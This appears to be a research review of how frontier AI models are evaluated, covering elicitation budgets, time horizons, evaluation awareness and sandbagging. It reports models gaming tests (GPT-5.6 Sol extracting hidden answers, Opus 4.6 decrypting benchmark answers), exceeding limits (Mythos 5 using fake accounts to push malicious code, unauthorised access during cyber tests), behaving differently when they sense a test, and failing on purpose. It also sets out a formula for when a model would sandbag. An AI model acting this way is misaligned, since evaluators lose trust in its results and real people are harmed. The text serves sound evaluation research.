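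For the strongest models, METR has had to rely on other evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one without developing more hard tasks. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Such an outside assessment depends heavily on how well the developer elicited its own model's abilities.

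### How far the setup moves a score

The harness made a large difference to GPT-4 Turbo's performance on buffer overflows, and with newer models the token budget can matter a great deal too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into and cross step by step. OpenAI reports that raising the budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

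The harness also has to help the model use such a budget, because a long attack produces more text than the context window can hold. One solution is compaction, which means replacing the older part of the record with a summary so the model can continue. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction than without it. A tester who left compaction out would have underrated the model without seeing any error message.

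*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how inference budget affects the performance of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The study used one simple harness with compaction and compared each benchmark's usual published budget with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
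|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. Scores on those benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. HealthBench is a real exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

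AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. The results in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) fit this explanation. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, larger budgets let agents explore more and gave them more chances to recover from mistakes, and scores rose. On a benchmark of defensive work, in which agents investigate an attack from its records, agents often spent the extra money on further searches after missing the vital clue.

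A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model it tested could finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that the best models could complete cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of roughly 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

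AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress. The limit makes models easier to compare over time, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit also skews the comparison somewhat, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

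Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models answer repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was right. This added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can test an exploit, but it overstates the help available to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

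Academic papers often don't make clear how a model was set up for testing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. Only 21% of the papers on reasoning models, which can write out a long train of thought before they answer, stated whether that feature was on. The median paper also tested a model that lagged the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks. That estimate depends on guesses about when most of the tests took place, and the lag was only a third as large in the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit did not repeat any of the tests with stronger models, so it does not show how many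 of the conclusions were wrong.

### What sixty failures prove

Suppose a model fails a task 60 times in a row. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^60, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 4.9%. The failures therefore rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence, but they still allow a rate of 4.9%. An attacker who makes 50 tries at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

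1 − (1 − 0.049)^50 ≈ 0.92.

More generally, if a tester fails n times out of n, an attacker with m tries could still have a chance of success as high as

1 − 0.05^(m/n).

When the attacker makes as many tries as the tester, this comes to 95%. To bring it below 10%, the tester needs about 28 failures for every try the attacker makes, or more than 1,400 failures against an attacker with 50 tries. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, 1,400 runs would cost between $14,000 and $84,000. A government institute could pay that for one important task, but could hardly pay it for every task in a large suite.

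The calculation assumes that every try is independent and has the same chance of success, so all 60 tries have to be at a single task. Six failed tries at each of ten tasks would leave room for a true success rate of up to 39% on any one of them. Success rates do differ a great deal between tasks. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of about the length at which it should succeed half the time, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

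AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show the same unevenness. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model solved 66.7% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks on a single try and 90.5% within five tries. If the model had had a 66.7% chance of solving each task on every try, it would have solved 99.6% of them within five. Evaluators therefore can't simply put an average success rate into the formula, because there are some tasks the model can't solve however often it tries.

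The attacker in the example also uses the same setup as the tester and can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Success is easy to recognise with an exploit that either breaks into a system or fails, but much harder with a laboratory method that takes weeks to test.

Most importantly, the model must be trying to succeed. If it fails on purpose, the 60 results measure its willingness rather than its ability, and it might succeed the first time it has a reason to. Repeating the same test more times would not fix this.

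### When the score is too high

Evaluators who push a model hard also give it more opportunities to cheat. METR encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. Its staff pay skilled contractors to attempt most of the tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the form

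P(t) = σ(b(log h − log t)).

Here t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the rising curve that exam designers use. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work by itself. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. A colleague who knew the project might need less.

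METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run on the same harness. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

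| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With GPT-5.4, removing the cheating had only halved the figure.

Each row of the table makes a different assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could have. Discarding the runs would be fair if the model had cheated on a typical mix of tasks, but here discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

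METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Two of them exceed 16 hours, above which its task suite gives unreliable results. Even below that limit, the results for long tasks are weakly supported, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, some of this cheating resembles a spurious failure. It reflects what the model was inclined to do, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often the model cheats. A harness that got the model to follow the rules might show how many of those tasks it could do honestly. Until someone tries this, 11.3 hours is better read as a cautious estimate of honest performance than as a measure of capability. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol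 was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

Time horizons must also be interpreted carefully when the model has not cheated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

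Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's November update to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A human judge is harder to fool than a buggy automatic scorer, but costs more and can grade far fewer runs.

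### When can evaluators stop?

The most widely discussed standard ties the tester's effort to the attacker's. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, look for the score a model could reach if it were enhanced about as much as a motivated bad actor would enhance it. They acknowledge that some further improvement is always possible, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. They consider requiring testers to put in more effort than an attacker, adjusted for the quality of that effort, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources.

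In a simple pass-or-fail test, a tester who only matches the attacker's number of tries, and fails every time, has not ruled out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. Testers can make up for this because, unlike attackers, they can use a model without refusals, tell it when an answer is right, and score partial progress. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps, so a few runs are enough to distinguish a model that stalls at step 5 from one that regularly reaches step 30, even if neither finishes.

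The same standard underlies Redwood Research's relative bound, in which a red team of testers stands in for the attackers. The red team can also use any better harnesses that outsiders publish, so it should keep up with lone attackers. But no red team can match the whole open-source community, which may keep improving a published model for years. Redwood therefore applies the argument to a model in fixed conditions and proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. This works as long as the developer keeps the model on secure servers and can respond to what it finds, but a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

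Matching human attackers does not address the danger that the model itself will behave worse in use than in testing. Redwood treats this as a separate problem, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, are likewise hopeful only about human misuse. They think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse if given better access than the public, including fine-tuning and a model without safety training. They want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

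Evaluators can also use the results to decide when to stop. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by testing whether a model still solves harder tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak once a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to a model's score. By that measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's suite of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

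A flat curve can also mislead, because it shows only that more of the same kind of effort does not help. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing to the score, but repeated answers added 14 points. Barnett and Thiergart point out in their other paper that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal.

Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls at first as the budget for each attempt grows, since very short attempts rarely succeed, and rises again once the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible budget for each attempt is the one at which cost per success is lowest. Evaluators can also compare cost per success directly with what an attacker could pay. At $10 an attempt, a success rate of 4.9% means about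 $200 per success, which is trivial for a criminal with a valuable target. If no attempt succeeds, evaluators cannot calculate the cost per success but can put a lower limit on it. After sixty failures at $10 each, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that a success costs more than about $200 in this setup.

A workable rule combining these ideas would have evaluators name the attacker they have in mind, give the red team at least that attacker's skill and tools, and raise the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker could pay. They would then report which condition ended the test. If their own money ran out first, the score would be only a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve, and a developer should not use it to argue that the model is safe.

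### Do companies still try too little?

In 2025 critics argued that the leading AI companies did too little to elicit their models' full capabilities and then cited the low scores as evidence of safety. For example, on a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from an older Claude model. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a similar test, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Critics also complained that companies disclosed too little about their setups for outsiders to judge the size of the problem.

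OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. GPT-5.5 got 16 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle, and it passed a cyber range scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeded. OpenAI also gave British and American government testers a version that refused less often. For GPT-5.6, it replaced single scores with curves showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning. It now describes avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure.

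The criticism also matters less where scores are high, because weak elicitation doesn't cast doubt on a success. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, and OpenAI already treats it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Weak elicitation does matter for the results that OpenAI uses to argue that the model falls short of its next threshold, "Critical", and for the scenario that GPT-5.5 failed. Sixteen failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%.

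The most important of those results came from a search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. GPT-5.5 researched for days and found credible leads, but did not produce a complete working exploit. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work. The campaigns involved some supervision and redirection, but a team of expert attackers might supply more of that judgement than the test did. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what the model can do in expert hands than of what it can do in this setup.

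The criticism therefore still holds in a narrower form. OpenAI no longer bases its main cyber results on one attempt per task, but AISI found that GPT-5.5's performance was still improving at limits of 50 million tokens on short tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges. In biology, outside testers at SecureBio evaluated the model with OpenAI's content filters off, but it still refused so often on one set of tasks that they could draw only limited conclusions.

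## Can models tell when they are being evaluated?

Many models can tell when they are being evaluated, at least when someone asks them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. Awareness matters for capability tests because even repeated failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if it was not trying. It matters even more for propensity tests, since good behaviour during a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. So far, researchers have mostly found that awareness changes how models behave in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. There is little evidence that it lowers capability scores.

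### What gives a test away

Tests tend to be neater than real work, which can give them away. A benchmark question is complete, with labelled parts and instructions for formatting the answer, while a real user may paste in half a file without saying what is wrong with it. When a model works as an agent, directory names and system settings can also reveal the test. The stakes may be implausible too. For example, a model sorting a company's email may find a plan to shut the model down and, a few messages later, material it could use to blackmail the person responsible.

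Some of these cues are easy to remove. A review on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that adding typos and a phrase such as "my teacher sent me this" drastically reduced awareness. For agents, evaluators have to imitate a whole working environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built one to test whether a model would sabotage safety research. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the users and the results of the tested model's commands. By default, the simulator sometimes supplied suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they rebuilt the tools and system prompt of Claude Code from its traffic.

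To check how closely the simulator matched real use, researchers summarised the tasks in logs of real Claude Code sessions at AISI and ran the same tasks through the simulator. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Better tools had made the simulated environment largely realistic, but models could still recognise transcripts from sabotage scenarios because of the task, and their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive.

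This second problem may be unavoidable. Evaluators want to know what a model would do in rare, high-stakes situations, and a model that knows how companies normally use it has good reason to find them suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion would not matter if the same tasks came up in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there.

Evaluators can also base tests on real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But everyday tasks offer few chances to do anything catastrophic. Anthropic seeds some tests with real internal sessions, but only sparingly, because the tests could become too specific to one situation and because a new model may treat a transcript begun by a different model as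 odd.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI left internet access on during its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer leaves access on by default.

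Training makes the problem worse, because models learn what tests look like. Anthropic found that one set of artificial scenarios used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios from the model's training. According to the LessWrong review, the share of runs on that set in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. The review also reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 faked good values on reworded versions of some published test prompts but not on the originals. METR took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to the original wording.

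### How evaluators measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, did this with 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. It reports results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The model was well above chance but ranked pairs in the wrong order about twice as often as people did. Both did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

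A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task. Evaluators therefore also count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be being tested, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers call this verbalised awareness. Souly and colleagues found none in GPT-5, but this is weak evidence of its absence because they had no access to the model's raw reasoning.

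These counts can also change for reasons unrelated to awareness. Petri's simulator can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious, so evaluators who count only the final version get a lower rate. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6, but notes titled *Evaluation Awareness* report that Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

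A falling count is just as ambiguous, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought itself in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, which may have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good to a reader. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

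To find awareness that a model does not write down, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that are clearly tests and texts that are clearly real use, and fit a simple classifier,

P(test) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w and b are fitted weights, and σ is the rising curve from 0 to 1. A probe can work on a model that never mentions tests. It may also be picking up something that merely accompanies tests, such as neat formatting, and it will miss awareness that the model stores in a more complicated form.

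A newer tool translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training favours informative descriptions, because leaving out too much makes the rebuilt activation inaccurate. It does not directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

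Anthropic used this tool on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it. It handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and pointing them towards friends and a therapist. The conversation never mentioned a test, but the tool described some of the activations as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

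### What the 2026 figures count

AISI has tested several Claude models for both recognition and disclosure. *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's briefing for policymakers, gives AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, the LessWrong review gives a share of turns, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a share of transcripts. The figures for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 come from Anthropic's system card for 5.2, as quoted by LessWrong author cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

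| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions of a possible test, with reasoning on (AISI) | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, preview | The same | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct identification of evaluations (AISI) | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness (AISI) | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns that showed awareness, mostly unstated (Anthropic) | 7.6% |
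| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which it privately considered a test (Anthropic) | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Transcripts in which internal awareness shaped a choice (Anthropic) | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The rows do not form a single trend, because only figures produced in the same way are comparable. A transcript contains many turns, so one suspicious turn in each of a few transcripts gives a low share of turns but a much higher share of transcripts. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, correct identification in AISI's tests rose from 72% to 80% while disclosure fell from 11% to 2.3%, so counting only disclosures would have suggested that awareness was falling.

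For Mythos 5.2, an investigating model reads each transcript alongside the translated activations, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 43% on this measure, clearly up from 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema fairly objects that the card gives little idea of which way the choices went or by how much. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or go along with one because it thinks nothing is at stake, and both would count towards the 43%.

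In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". It calls the behavior "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was meant to show. OpenAI also warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

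### What changes when researchers suppress it

To learn whether awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and hold the test constant. One method is activation steering. If v is a direction in the activations that corresponds to "this is a test", researchers replace h with

h + λv

while the model runs. A negative λ weakens the signal and a positive one strengthens it. They then compare the model's behaviour with and without the change.

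In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, so some of its apparent good conduct had depended on recognising the test. It still misbehaved no more than earlier Claude models.

The other method is to edit the model's written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes such an experiment in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model took more covert actions when his team removed passages about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages from its other transcripts. The change was clear but incomplete. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have several conflicting goals, or that it may still be aware of the test after the visible passages are deleted.

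Results for other models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted reasoning about tests into openly available models and found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

A small effect can also mean that the intervention was weak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero. Saying only that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Steering the model's activations also worked less well than denying the evaluation. In at least one round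 of its tests, Anthropic steered only a middle layer, so some awareness may have remained in other layers.

Steering can change other traits too. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a small open model towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. If sycophancy and evaluation awareness are linked, suppressing awareness could also make a model less sycophantic, and that might be why its behaviour changes.

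The largest recent effect comes from a much simpler test by another LessWrong author. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable models in an environment with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, but the size of Fable 5.2's drop is hard to attribute to chance.

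Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how training teaches models about being judged, describes Google DeepMind work in which Gemini models behaved worse when they took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. One reasoned that the puzzle's solution was plainly to blackmail someone. Xiong and colleagues also found in 2025 that models were more deceptive when prompts were worded like tests. Rewriting the prompts to look more like ordinary use reduced deception by about 25% on average, according to the LessWrong review.

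A model can also do real harm if it wrongly believes that its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic has since begun measuring how readily a model takes dangerous actions after concluding that its surroundings are not real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 take such actions much less often than Mythos 5.

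### Do capability scores change?

All of these experiments compared behavior, such as refusals, deception, shortcuts and covert actions. They show that awareness can change the results of a propensity test, but they don't measure how much it changes a capability score. Steering is a poor way to measure this because it can damage the model. In the sycophancy study, some steering settings made the model write invalid code in more than 10% of cases. If a steered model scored lower on a hard task, the damage could be the cause. A higher score would be much more informative, since damage is unlikely to improve performance.

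In the best documented case of awareness affecting a capability test, it could have inflated the score. The test, BrowseComp, measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and its makers encrypted the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so the score partly reflected its ability to identify benchmarks.

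The effect on shortcuts can also change capability scores. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. A line about testing cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four fifths. Such a line could also lower a model's score under any rule that counts cheating as success, although the model's honest ability would be unchanged.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, on dangerous capability tests. It had a model grade 800 transcripts, 500 from biology and chemistry tests of the helpful-only version and 300 from cybersecurity tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs that Mythos 5.1 had considered or attempted sandbagging. This light check used only the transcripts, so it would probably miss a model that held back without writing anything about it, but it suggests that open, deliberate failure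 is rare in these tests.

### How much does awareness take away from a test?

Anthropic and Apollo Research draw different conclusions about how serious the problem is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more verbalised awareness of being tested than in earlier models, and activations that largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic writes that this awareness has "so far shown only modest behavioral effects", and treats the trend as something to watch. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, because a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Apollo was given early versions of Opus 4.6 and decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

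A little algebra shows when each is right. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs and always behaves well in those. If evaluators see misconduct in a share R of all runs, the rate in the runs that it takes for real is

R / (1 − a).

If a model recognises 80% of test runs and misbehaves only in the others, a measured misbehaviour rate of 2% means that it misbehaves in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise. Recognition also weakens the evidence from clean runs. After 100 runs without misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on the rate is usually about 3%. If the model recognised 80 of those runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises to about 14%. If it recognised 98, only two runs count, and the bound rises to about 78%.

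This is a worst case, because it assumes that recognition always produces good behaviour, which it did not in Apollo's experiment. If recognition changes behaviour only slightly, as Anthropic reports for Sonnet 5, most of the evidence still holds. But that estimate comes from interventions that may leave much of the awareness in place, and the effect can change sharply between versions of a model, as Fable 5.2 shows. A developer that wants to rely on the effect being small therefore needs to measure it again for each model and publish its direction and size, as cheema asks.

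Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusation because the model so often said it was in a test, according to a passage reproduced by Willison (2025). Apollo said it could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, as Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports. After the incident in AISI's cyber tests, later Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

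### Why realism helps capability tests less

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, just as students know when they are sitting an exam and usually try harder because of it. To conclude that a model hid an ability, evaluators need evidence that it had a reason to do worse, acted on that reason, and could otherwise have done the task. In Anthropic's readouts of Mythos 5.1, recognising a test was only loosely connected to how the model behaved. In some transcripts it apparently recognised a test and behaved well without saying so, while in others it apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway.

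More realistic tests are most useful for measuring propensity, or what a model tends to do. If a model declines to blackmail a fictional executive in an obviously staged office, evaluators learn little about what it would do in a real one. They learn more if it cannot tell the office is staged. In a capability test, a success counts even if the model knew it was being tested. For example, an exploit that works in a sealed test environment shows that the model can write it.

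If a model fails a capability test, making the test more realistic helps only if the model was holding back because it recognised the test. Even then it may not help much, because the subject alone can prompt the model to hold back. A model inclined to hide its knowledge of dangerous pathogens could do so whenever they came up, however natural the conversation. To draw out a model's full ability, testers switch off safeguards, allow many attempts and tell the model when an answer is wrong. Each of these makes the test easier to recognise, but dropping them would weaken the elicitation, and the score might fall for that reason alone.

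## Why would a model hide what it can do, and has any done so?

A model would have a reason to hide an ability if it expected a high score to threaten one of its goals, for example by leading developers to retrain it or restrict its use. Several models have scored low on purpose in experiments, but in nearly all of these the researchers supplied the goal, the threat or an explicit instruction to do badly. The 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 report no confirmed case of a model deliberately failing a capability test without any of these.

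### The argument for sandbagging

A model could have a reason to hide what it can do if it has a goal that extends beyond the test and expects a high score to lead to something that would interfere with that goal, such as unlearning (training that removes knowledge or skills). Without a goal that extends beyond the test, nothing that happens afterwards would matter to it. If the model also recognises that it is being tested and can fail without revealing that it is failing on purpose, a low score serves its goal better than a high one.

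A model that weighed up its options would fail on purpose when

qL > (1 − q)W + dP.

Here q is the probability the model assigns to the threat being real, and L is the loss to its goal if the developer carried out the threat. W is the loss to its goal from doing the task badly if there were no threat, d is the probability that evaluators notice, and P is the loss to the model if they do. A model that has no goal beyond the task has an L of zero and never gains by failing, however sure it is that it is being tested.

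The most doubtful part of the argument is whether current models have such goals. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight reasoning models obvious tests in which they faced a threat, such as decommissioning, and could avoid it through misconduct. A model with a hidden goal should have behaved well and said it did so because it was probably being monitored. None of the 13 did this reliably. They mostly either declined out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging the test. The tests measured misconduct rather than low scores, and they did not include most of the leading closed models.

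The expectation that high scores have consequences is much closer to the truth. Anthropic restricted frontier biology in Fable 5 partly because Mythos 5 had done so well in tests, and a model could learn about such policies from public documents. But the usual consequence is more classifiers and stricter vetting of customers, which don't change the model's goals. When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. A model whose main goal was to keep its values would have lost little by scoring high.

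Haroen and colleagues also tested how much deliberate failure depends on the model believing the threat. They used a prompt to give a hidden goal to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, and asked it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they added a note saying that the questions stood in for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi deliberately failed 43% of the questions with the note and none without it. The figure was not higher because Kimi often doubted the note, as its written reasoning shows. It doubted the note in half of the runs and failed on purpose in only about 6% of those. In the 42% of runs where it accepted the note, it failed on purpose about 95% of the time.

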